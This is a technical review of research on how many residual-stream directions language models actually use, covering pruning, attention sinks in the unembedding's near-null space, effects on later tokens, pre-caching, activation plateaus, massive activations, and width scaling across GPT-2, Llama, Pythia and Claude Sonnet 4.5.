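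*How can representation dimension dominate structurally pruned LLMs?* (2025) derives formulas that estimate a pruned model's performance from the dimension of its representations. If such formulas hold widely, they could predict how much performance drops when dimensions are removed, without a separate test at every width. Either approach still requires specifying which text the smaller model must handle.

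### One text and all text

If a model still performs well after some directions are removed, the number remaining is an upper limit on how many it needs for that text and measure of success. A failed removal doesn't establish a lower limit, because removing a different set of directions might have worked. Retraining the model after a removal changes how it uses the remaining directions, so the result shows how few directions the model can be trained to use, which may be fewer than the original model uses.

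The 1,886 directions are a limit of this kind for the probability of one passage, with the subspace fitted to that passage. SliceGPT has to use one subspace per block for every text. Removing 10% of the width raises the average loss by 0.07 in Llama 2 7B and 0.11 in Llama 2 70B, but by only 0.015 in OPT 13B. Removing the first 10% therefore has little effect in some models, but the Llama results give no evidence of a large set of directions that can be removed without raising the loss on general text.

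This is compatible with effective ranks below 10 on single inputs, because the sensitive directions change with the context and a subspace that works for all text has to include all of them. The effects of removing weak directions also add up when a method deletes hundreds of them together. A more direct test of the low effective ranks would be to choose which directions to keep separately for each input, by sensitivity instead of variance, and measure the KL divergence after deleting the rest.

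## Do directions that leave the next token unchanged affect later text?

These directions can affect later text because attention at later positions reads the activations at earlier ones. Suppose a text begins "Marie moved to Lyon in 2010, and she still lives in". At "Lyon", the model has to predict "in", which could follow almost any city name. Several tokens later it has to predict a city, and attention heads there can read the activation at "Lyon". A perturbation that changes which city that activation represents could leave the first prediction unchanged but change the later one to "Paris". Someone who measured only next-token KL at "Lyon" would classify the direction as insensitive.

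The size of this effect depends on the layer. A perturbation after layer 10 reaches later positions only through the attention blocks of layers above 10. No attention block follows the last MLP, so its output can change later text only by changing the next token. The entropy neurons in GPT-2's last layer therefore directly affect only the current prediction.

### KL divergence over a continuation

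To include later text, one can compare the model's distributions over whole continuations. This means sampling a continuation from the unperturbed model, feeding the same tokens to the perturbed model, and adding up the KL divergences at every position:

KL over n tokens = average over samples of (KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₙ)

KL₁ is the usual next-token divergence, and no term can be negative, so the total is at least KL₁. Suppose a perturbation has no effect until the sixth token, so KL₁ is zero. At the sixth token, half of the continuations reach a choice between "Paris" and "Rome", and the perturbation changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each. This adds 0.37 to the divergence for those continuations, or about 0.18 when averaged over all continuations.

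For small steps, each token position has its own sensitivity matrix, built from the Jacobian of the logits at that position, and the sum of these matrices measures the combined effect on the predictions. Adding the matrices for later tokens cannot lower any of the sorted eigenvalues, so the number above a fixed threshold can only stay the same or rise. The participation ratio can rise or fall. If the next token depends equally on two directions, with eigenvalues of 1 and 1, and later tokens add 98 to the first, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.02.

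Experiments that perturb many positions at once, such as Lee and Heimersheim's, include some of the effect on later tokens. But they mix it with the immediate effect, so they don't show whether a direction matters only later.

A method that takes less compute is to let the model generate text greedily, always taking the most likely token, and record the first token that differs from the unperturbed text. This misses any change in probability that leaves the top token the same. It can also exaggerate small changes, because when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny perturbation can change which one the model picks and therefore the text that follows.

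### Attention sinks in the near-null space

The near-null space of the unembedding seems suited to storing information for later, since a signal there barely changes the current logits. Cancedda (2024) started from this idea in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* but found a different use for the space. The study covers Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and examines the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values (256 of 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model).

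Cancedda removed parts of the residual stream after one layer at a time and measured the average loss on 405 English web texts. In the 13-billion-parameter model, removing even a small share of the directions after layer 3 raised the loss considerably if they included the near-null ones. Removing only the signals that are weak in both the embedding and the unembedding did more damage than removing random directions, up to about layer 20 or 25 of 40.

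An attention head's weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant to it. Trained models commonly put the surplus weight on the first token, usually a special marker for the beginning of the text. Xiao and colleagues described this pattern in 2023 and called it an attention sink.

Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 10 and each of 100 other tokens a score of 0. After the softmax, the first token gets 99.5% of the weight and the other 100 share 0.5%, so the head copies almost nothing from them. If a perturbation lowers the first token's score to 0, the other tokens together get 99% of the weight, and the head adds an average of their contents to the current activation.

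In the 13-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 3 adds a very long vector to the activation at the first token, almost entirely within the near-null space. Heads in later layers use this vector as their attention sink. The last few layers erase it and replace it with the first token's prediction. The vector therefore has little effect on the prediction at its own position, but removing it disrupts attention at every later position.

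Two further experiments support this account. In the first, Cancedda swapped the filtered components between texts, at the same layer and position. The first token's activation is the same for every text, so the swap left the sink intact while altering all the other activations, and the sharp penalty for losing the last 5% disappeared. In the second, Cancedda filtered only the first token, and the penalty returned.

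The sink may add very little to the dimension count. The first token's activation doesn't depend on the text, so the sink vector at a given layer is always the same, and one direction could hold it. The swap experiment suggests that the specific content of the near-null space matters much less at other positions, at least for the average loss. Some later tokens also attract a lot of attention and have unusually strong near-null components from about layer 13, but their activations are nearly perpendicular to the first token's. Cancedda could not tell whether they are additional sinks.

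Cancedda then kept the near-null 5% of directions and removed, after layer 12, the 25% with the next-smallest singular values. The loss rose from 2.47 to 2.74, which Cancedda considers low. But that is a 31% rise in perplexity from a cut at a single layer, so those 1,280 directions do affect the model's predictions. Removing 10 to 20% of directions at any layer left the generated text coherent as long as the sink was kept. Filters that removed the sink from an early layer often made the model repeat itself, in one case producing "1969" over and over.

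These results come from one model family and a small sample of text, and sinks may form differently in other models. The near-null space may also have other uses. Kuleshova and colleagues report retrieval from earlier text there, which is closer to what Cancedda originally expected to find.

### Splitting the stream around the predicted token

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, an August 2026 preprint by Nelson Guda, looks for delayed effects across the whole residual stream. It covers eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, ten of them instruction-tuned. Guda divides each activation into four perpendicular parts.

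| Part | Directions it contains | Participation ratio on constrained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| P | The unembedding vector of the token the model predicts | 1 |
| D | Those along which activations vary most between prompts, after removing P | 4.0 on average |
| S | Those with the most remaining variation, after removing P and D | 10.5 on average |
| F | Everything else, about 99% of the width or more | 33 to 65 |

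The constrained prompts are short questions with one-token answers, such as whether 2 + 2 equals 4. On these prompts, P, D and S together have fewer than 20 effective dimensions in every instruction-tuned model tested, and the number has no clear relation to model width, which ranges from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda calls these three parts the "prediction interface" and argues that larger models expand F rather than the interface.

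The name is a little misleading, because Guda chose D and S for how much activations vary along them, not for how strongly they affect the prediction. Both are perpendicular to P. Averaged over the layers, P is also about 84 to 87 degrees from the directions of greatest variance, so removing it probably changes those directions very little. Guda acknowledges that the study did not test another token's unembedding vector or a random direction in place of P.

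The small counts also result largely from the prompts. The constrained set has 14 questions, each worded 16 ways by switching four features of the prompt on or off. If each question and each switch simply added a fixed vector to the activation, the 224 activations would vary along at most 17 directions (13 for the questions and 4 for the switches), regardless of the model's width. The average participation ratio of D was 13.6 on 96 story openings, compared with 4.0 on the constrained set. Guda agrees that the prompts determine the count.

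### One perturbation in an early layer

Guda first perturbed each part once, about an eighth of the way through the layers, and measured next-token KL divergence on 40 constrained prompts. A rotation turns the component to a random direction within its part. Scrambling F shuffles its coordinates and flips some of their signs without changing its length.

| Perturbation | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
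| F scrambled | 2.846 |
| D rotated | 0.052 |
| F halved | 0.047 |
| S rotated | 0.038 |
| D halved | 0.010 |
| S halved | 0.005 |
| P halved | 0.001 |

Scrambling F had by far the largest effect, but F contains thousands of directions. Dividing each divergence by the number of directions gives about 0.0006 per direction in F and 0.013 per direction in D, which has roughly four. The comparison is rough because the divergences are too large to add exactly and the perturbations move the activation by different distances. But the figure for F combines many small effects, so most single directions in F could still be insensitive.

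Guda also concludes from the 60-fold gap between scrambling and halving F that direction matters more than length. Part of that gap arises because scrambling moves F farther, by about 1.4 times its length compared with 0.5 times for halving. The quadratic formula would therefore predict an eightfold gap even if the output were equally sensitive to movement in either direction.

Rotating D had a small effect partly because the angle between D and its original direction shrank on the way to the output. The angle was about 102 degrees right after the rotation, but below 2 degrees by the second-to-last layer in all seven dense models. It shrank less in two of the three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. At the same layer, it was 4.3 degrees in Mixtral and 4.7 degrees in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, or about 30 degrees in the latter on more varied prompts.

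Guda describes this as repair by later layers, but some of it could be dilution, since activations usually grow with depth. Suppose D has length 1 when it is rotated by 100 degrees, and later layers then add the same vector of length 60 along D's directions in both the original and the perturbed run. The angle between the two versions of D falls to about 1.5 degrees at most, even though the original difference remains.

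One measurement fits dilution better than repair. In Mistral 7B, the angle between the two runs was 0.59 degrees at the second-to-last layer and 39.48 degrees at the last. Guda attributes this jump to the final projection and leaves the last layer out. But the jump could also occur if the last layer removed a large shared component that had been masking the difference. Measuring the distance between the runs, as well as the angle, would help distinguish the two explanations.

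### When the text changes

To test whether the rotations change later text, Guda repeated them at every step of greedy generation, about 70% of the way through the layers. The test used 80 story openings and the ten instruction-tuned models. The test also included the 33 to 51 directions within F along which activations vary most between prompts, and 12 random directions as a control.

| Directions rotated | Matching tokens before the first difference, mean | Texts that differ from the first token | Texts that become a different kind of response |
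|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.17 | 64.0% | 42.3% |
| S | 5.63 | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| Highest-variance part of F | 6.52 | 23.1% | 6.5% |
| 12 random directions | later than all the others | – | 1.5% |

In one example, Llama 8B had to continue a sentence about theories of consciousness. With D rotated, it began by commenting that the question was incomplete. With S rotated, it reproduced the original text for 25 tokens and then discussed the "hard problem" of consciousness. The average delay before the text diverged from the original was longer for S than for D in all ten models, although in GPT-OSS 120B rotating S changed the first token more often than rotating D.

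Guda takes the delay as a sign that D controls the immediate output and S the later course of the text, but a weak immediate effect would produce the same delay. The rotation acts at every step, so a difference at the sixth token may come from the rotation at that step. If each rotation had a 15% chance of changing the top token, independently of the others, the output would match the unrotated text for 5.7 tokens on average. S also has less variance than D, so rotating it probably moves the activation a shorter distance.

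The boundary between D and S is partly arbitrary too. Guda sets the number of directions in D from the participation ratio but caps it at 12, and caps S at 16. On the story openings, the ratio for D averaged about 22 at this layer, so both D and S reached their caps in every model. Without the cap, D would have included about ten of the directions assigned to S.

A different experiment gives better evidence of delayed effects. Guda altered F only once, at the start of generation, and then let the model produce up to 64 tokens. The figures cover 84 varied prompts in each of ten models, and the "only later" column is 100% minus the other two columns.

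| Single change to F | Differs from the first token | Differs only later | Never differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved, 12% of the way through the layers | 12.4% | 48.8% | 38.8% |
| Halved, 70% of the way through | 28.5% | 24.1% | 47.4% |
| Scrambled, 12% of the way through | 64.8% | 29.1% | 6.1% |
| Scrambled, 70% of the way through | 83.3% | 7.1% | 9.6% |

In almost half of the cases, halving F early in the network left the first token unchanged but changed the text later. Both runs had the same input tokens until the texts diverged, so the difference must have come from attention reading the altered activation. Halving F at 70% of the depth, where fewer attention blocks remain to read the activation, caused these later changes less often.

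The first token can stay the same even if its probability distribution changes, and some of the later differences may be near-ties between tokens that a small change reversed. Halving F also changes thousands of directions at once. So the experiment shows delayed effects but doesn't identify any direction that has only a delayed effect.

Directions within F also differ greatly in importance. Guda rotated the 64 directions along which F changes most from token to token (10 in Mistral 7B), again at every step. About 92% of the resulting texts were incoherent, compared with 9% when the rotated directions were those along which F varies most between prompts. A direction can therefore fall outside the "prediction interface" and still be essential for producing coherent text.

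### Do models store information for future tokens?

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model could come to hold information that a later position uses. In pre-caching, the model computes features for a later prediction that are irrelevant to the current one. In the "breadcrumbs" case, the model computes features for the current prediction, and the same features also help with later ones. A sensitivity test based on next-token KL should therefore detect breadcrumbs but could miss pre-cached information entirely.

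Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because it adjusts the activation at each position to reduce the loss at later positions as well as at that one. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models in which later losses do not influence earlier activations. If myopic models perform much worse than ordinary ones, the task benefits from pre-caching.

They first built a task that requires a model to compute values before it needs them. The model reads a sequence of random numbers x₁, x₂, … and gives an answer at each position n. The answer is usually xₙ, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small model can do this well if it computes each sine when the number arrives, but does poorly if it has to compute all ten at once.

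| p | Scaled loss, ordinary training | Scaled loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26. At p = 0.01, the model has about a 90% chance of never needing a given sine, but ordinary training still led it to compute them all.

Wu and colleagues found sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary model's activation at position n after the first layer, although the answer at position n never depends on it. The value was still there after the second layer, along directions that the output matrix discards. Changing it after the first layer should not affect the answer at position n, but should change any of the next ten answers that require the sum.

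In natural language, Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 small, whose performance suffered little from myopic training. Pre-caching became more important with scale and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B. Next-token KL may therefore miss less in GPT-2 than in larger models. This evidence is indirect, because a model that can do nearly as well without pre-caching may still pre-cache when trained ordinarily. The sink vector in Llama 2 looks like a case of pre-caching, since the model erases it before predicting the next token at that position.

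Researchers have also studied how far ahead the stored information extends. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), earlier researchers trained a linear probe that could predict the model's output four tokens ahead, though only from some layers. Others found that the newline between two paragraphs contains information about the topic of the next one. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the activations for a prompt share with those at later generated tokens. In models trained on artificial grammars, most of the shared information concerned the next few tokens, but in models trained to find paths, it extended much further. These measurements do not show that the models use the information.

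### From "insensitive" to "unused"

The layer mainly determines how safely one can infer that an insensitive direction is unused. After the last attention block, a direction can directly affect only the current prediction. If a step of a given size along it leaves that prediction unchanged, the model is not using a change of that size on that input. This inference fails in earlier layers because attention also carries information from the same activation to later positions.

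The low counts for single inputs, such as Wang and colleagues', cover only the next token, so they may omit directions that affect later text. Counting those directions as well might add one for a sink but many more for facts from the text, since different later predictions may depend on different facts.

A direct test would take the directions with the smallest eigenvalues of K at a middle layer, replace the activation's components along all of them at one position with components from another text, and measure KL divergence over the next 50 or 100 tokens. If the divergence stayed close to zero across varied texts, those directions could fairly be called unused for that kind of text. If it was low at the first token but rose later, the directions would be holding information that next-token tests miss.

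## Do the findings from GPT-2 hold in larger models?

Some of the findings hold in open models with up to about 9 billion parameters. As in GPT-2 small, the output is far more sensitive to a few directions than to the rest, and most of the models tested also have activation plateaus. Researchers have not shown that any particular number or share of sensitive directions holds in larger models. They have rarely measured the same quantity in small and large models, and where they have, the models differ in more than width.

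### Unequal sensitivity

Mudarisov and colleagues compared strong and weak eigenvectors of K in ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Shafran and Geva found small sensitive subspaces in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both studies support the claim that most directions are insensitive, but neither gives a comparable figure for GPT-2 small.

Wang and colleagues applied one test to GPT-2 small and two larger models. They steered each model towards a different verb ending, such as "runs" instead of "run", in two ways. One followed the gradient of the target directly, and the other used K to correct the gradient so that other predictions would change as little as possible. They compared the two methods when both had changed the verb ending by the same amount, taking the ratio of how much each disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens. If all directions were equally sensitive,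 the correction would not change the steering direction and the ratio would be 1.

The median ratio was 1.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.8 in Llama 3 8B and 2.5 in Qwen3 8B, so unequal sensitivity matters at least as much in the larger models. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the GPT-2 figure includes late layers, where the correction tends to help less.

Picozzi made a similar comparison with other targets but measured disturbance as accumulated KL divergence. In 18 combinations of model and target, steering without K caused about 11 to 127 times as much divergence as steering with it. These ratios show that sensitivity is very uneven across directions, but not how many directions leave the output unchanged. A few very sensitive directions could produce a large ratio whether the others had no effect or a moderate one.

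The count also mostly rises towards later layers in larger models. Among the larger models Wang and colleagues studied, it rises in Qwen3 8B but not in Llama 3 8B.

### Plateaus

The evidence for plateaus covers more models and uses more consistent methods. Janiak and colleagues found sharper jumps in larger OLMo and Qwen2 models, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the same procedure on all six of their models. By default, they rotated the activation at layer 2 and measured the response at the second-to-last layer, because the last layer behaves atypically.

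This method works well for detecting plateaus but not for comparing their sizes between models, because the perturbation would pass through about 10 layers in GPT-2 small and about 40 in Gemma 2 9B.

### Removing and swapping layers

Earlier researchers had tested robustness by removing whole layers. This is also a perturbation, usually a large one, because it removes everything the layer would have added to the residual stream. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that removing any other single layer barely raised perplexity.

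Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended this to four GPT-2 models, from small to XL, and four Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, then measured the KL divergence between the original and altered models' outputs on a million tokens of text. Either change to the first layer drastically changed the output. Both had much less effect in the middle layers, where swapping two layers did less damage than removing one. The models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy, evidently not counting changes to the first layer.

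Models with more layers were more robust. But one layer is a twelfth of GPT-2 small and a forty-eighth of GPT-2 XL, so the trend doesn't show that larger models better tolerate a perturbation of a given size.

Lad and colleagues also found GPT-2 more robust than Pythia. Swapping the last two layers left GPT-2's predictions largely intact but made Pythia's close to useless. They suspect this is because GPT-2 was trained with dropout and has fewer parameters in each layer. If they are right, GPT-2 may be unusually robust, and findings from it may not generalise to other models.

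A model may also tolerate the loss of a layer because neighbouring layers make similar changes, even if it is sensitive to the directions in which that layer writes. Gahtan (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how quickly the residual stream stops resembling its earlier values in sixteen models from families including Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen3.5. In fifteen of them, the stream changed more slowly than it would have if every layer's update were perpendicular to the others. Gahtan attributes this mainly to correlated updates and warns against reading it as evidence that the models don't use their depth.

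### What is particular to GPT-2 small

In an experiment with random steps, a wider model can look less sensitive when only its width has changed. Suppose that in two models K has ten eigenvalues of 1 and the rest are zero, so each output depends on exactly ten directions. A random step of length 1 then causes an average divergence of 0.0065 in a model of width 768, but only 0.0012 in a model of width 4,096. With a threshold of 0.005, most random directions would count as sensitive in the first model and almost none in the second.

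LayerNorm has a much smaller effect. Wang and colleagues point out that the directions it removes from each block's input don't accumulate across layers, so switching to RMSNorm changes the number of inert directions by about one.

GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so its residual stream contains position information from the start. Pythia and Llama instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares and add nothing to the stream. GPT-2 may therefore have some directions, especially in early layers, that matter because attention uses them to locate tokens. A model with rotary embeddings needs such directions less, although it could still create them.

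Unlike some larger models, GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. If the unembedding hardly responds to a direction, token embeddings hardly differ along it either. A model with separate matrices can use that direction to distinguish input tokens even if its unembedding hardly responds to it, which could change the counts near both ends of the network. Some newer models, such as Gemma, still use one matrix for both.

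Unlike GPT-2, Pythia models have rotary embeddings and separate input and output matrices, according to *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026). Janiak and colleagues still saw stable regions in Pythia, and also in Llama, which uses RMSNorm. So stable regions do not depend on learned position vectors, tied embeddings or LayerNorm. The number of sensitive directions might still depend on them. Testing this would require training models that differ in only one of these features, which none of the sensitivity studies has done.

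### A few very large coordinates

Newer models, like GPT-2, have a few activation coordinates with extremely large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports at most four such values among the roughly 40,000 in a hidden state of Llama 2 7B, often several orders of magnitude above the median. Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B have them too. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models and found that the large values first appear in the first layer's MLP and that residual connections then carry most of them forward.

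The large values may arise because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate results and the eventual answer. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested this by giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer. The large values reappeared in that channel, at the first token and in a fixed coordinate, and training the channel to be sparse made them more extreme. The researchers take this as a sign that the values are useful, though both models were small.

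These coordinates can distort a sensitivity count in several ways, including through normalisation. Suppose 767 coordinates have a size of 1 and one has a size of 1,000. RMSNorm then divides everything by about 36, instead of by 1 without the large coordinate. A small step along the other coordinates therefore has about 1/36 of the effect on the next block's normalised input. At the final normalisation, the quadratic formula would give a KL divergence about 1,300 times smaller. A threshold count could fall almost to zero, while the effective rank might hardly change because it ignores the overall scale.

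Large values also affect dimension counts based on variance. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 for the first token in every 128 and 0 for all other tokens, while the other 767 coordinates each have a variance of 1. The large coordinate then accounts for 91% of the total variance, and the participation ratio is 1.2. Leaving out those first tokens raises the ratio to 767. A covariance-matched random direction would also be affected, because it would point mostly along the large coordinate.

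The results also depend on the choice of intervention. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which setting the large values to zero severely damaged a model but replacing them with their averages did little harm. The model depends on these values, but they are nearly the same for every input and so carry almost no information about the text. Cancedda's attention sink in Llama 2 behaves similarly. Deleting the coordinate would make it appear essential, while replacing its value with the one from another text would show no effect.

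Tests at the last position of a short text avoid some of these problems, since massive activations usually occur at the first token. The problems are more likely to affect studies that perturb every position or set the size of the perturbation as a fraction of the activation's norm.

### Does the count grow with width?

In the table, only rows with the same letter use the same measure.

| Group | Model | Width | Measure | Count | Share of width | Source |
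|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-2 small | 768 | Effective rank of K, all eigenvalues | 18 to 131 | 2.4 to 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| B | Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | Effective rank of K, top 50 eigenvalues | 4.3 to 5.6 | 0.10 to 0.14% | Wang and colleagues |
| B | Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | Effective rank of K, top 50 eigenvalues | 3.2 to 6.1 | 0.08 to 0.15% | Wang and colleagues |
| C | Gemma 4 E4B | 2,560 | Effective rank of the Jacobian product | 5.9 | 0.23% | Fernando and Guitchounts |
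| C | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | Effective rank of the Jacobian product | 6.7 | 0.16% | Fernando and Guitchounts |
| C | OLMo 3 7B | 4,096 | Effective rank of the Jacobian product | about 42 | 1.0% | Fernando and Guitchounts |
| D | Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | Participation ratio of feature scores | about 280 | 12% | Sarkar and Deka |

Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B have the same width and number of layers, yet their counts differ sixfold, so width can't explain the gap. Gemma 4 E4B is much narrower than Llama but has nearly the same count. Differences in training or architecture evidently matter a good deal.

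Groups A and B would be the most informative to compare, because both come from K and from similar texts about verb endings. But Wang and colleagues left out 4,046 eigenvalues for each larger model, which makes the comparison difficult. For the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, they report an effective rank of 5.6. If the missing eigenvalues were all equal, the true figure would be about 15 if they made up 10% of the total, and about 35 if they made up 20%. A figure of 15 is below every GPT-2 figure in the table, but 35 is above GPT-2's count at layer 6. The larger models may well use a smaller share of their width, but whether they use fewer directions depends on the missing eigenvalues. Recomputing GPT-2's counts from only its top 50 eigenvalues would make the two groups comparable.

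Picozzi's output spectra cover a wider range of model sizes with one method, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fall roughly as 1/rank. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) lists widths of 512 and 4,096 for the smallest and largest Pythia models in that range. The next table shows what would happen if the 1/rank pattern held for the entire spectrum.

| Width | Participation ratio | Share of width | Effective rank | Share of width |
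|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 28 | 5.5% | 117 | 23% |
| 4,096 | 48 | 1.2% | 431 | 11% |

Both counts would grow, but more slowly than width, so their share of the width would fall. This extrapolates well beyond the ranks Picozzi measured, and the counts at middle layers could behave differently.

Better predictions might also offset the growth. Larger models usually predict text more accurately and often concentrate probability on fewer tokens, which should lower the count on the same text. A wider model could therefore have more directions available but use fewer for a typical prediction.

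Two other comparisons across sizes don't settle the question, although both seem to show no growth. Sarkar and Deka count the same number of features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B because of how they set the threshold. Guda's *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports participation ratios of 2.89 to 7.21 for the D directions in eight base models, and the ratios don't increase systematically with width. However, they reflect variation between a few short questions, not sensitivity, and wider models might still show more directions on ordinary text.

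Mudarisov and colleagues plot one measure of sensitivity for ten models, but modest differences between sizes are hard to read from the plots. The Pythia family would allow a cleaner test. Its 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and its 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096. Computing all of K's eigenvalues for each pair on the same text would show how the count changes with width at a fixed depth. GPT-2 is less suitable because its larger versions are both wider and deeper.

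### Evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports related measurements from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. For each layer, the researchers computed the Jacobian from an activation to the final residual stream at the same position and all later ones. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts and multiplied it by the unembedding, which gives one direction for each vocabulary token. On average, moving an activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. The "J-space" is the set of all sums of a few of these directions with positive weights.

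In the middle layers, a median of about 25 of the directions are active at once. Adding more improves the reconstruction of the activation no more than adding random directions would. Together, the active directions never explain more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random ones explain.

Different directions are active in different contexts, so the 25 active directions are not a fixed 25-dimensional subspace like those in the table. Together, the directions for all tokens span most of the residual stream in the middle layers.

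The J-space directions have a large causal effect for the small share of variance they account for. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Before it answered, they replaced the representation of its chosen item with that of another. Only 6 to 7% of the variance in a typical concept's representation lies in the J-space, but swapping just that part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the researchers defined the directions by their effect on which tokens the model produces.

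A further experiment removed the ten most active directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for the ten most likely next tokens. Most predictions on ordinary text changed relatively little. But accuracy on questions that require two steps of reasoning fell from almost perfect to almost zero when the band was widest. These directions could therefore appear fairly unimportant in a sensitivity test that averages next-token KL over ordinary text, even though some tasks depend on them.

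The model also shows something like a plateau. When the researchers blended the input embeddings of two country names, activations in the early layers changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network onward, activations stayed close to one country's as the proportions changed, then switched abruptly to the other's. The switch remained about equally sharp in later layers, whereas in GPT-2 Large it became sharper with each further layer. This test measures activations at the blended token, not the model's prediction, so it shows only that many different blends produce almost the same activations in later layers.

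No developer or outside researcher appears to have published the eigenvalues of K for a frontier model. The closest thing to a published sensitivity spectrum for a model of this kind is a plot in the same paper. It shows the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variation among the token directions. The fraction is small in early layers, jumps about a third of the way through the model, and rises again near the end. The plot uses a Jacobian averaged over contexts, so effects that cancel between contexts may make the early layers look lower-dimensional than they are. The plot also includes effects on later tokens and omits the probability weighting in K.
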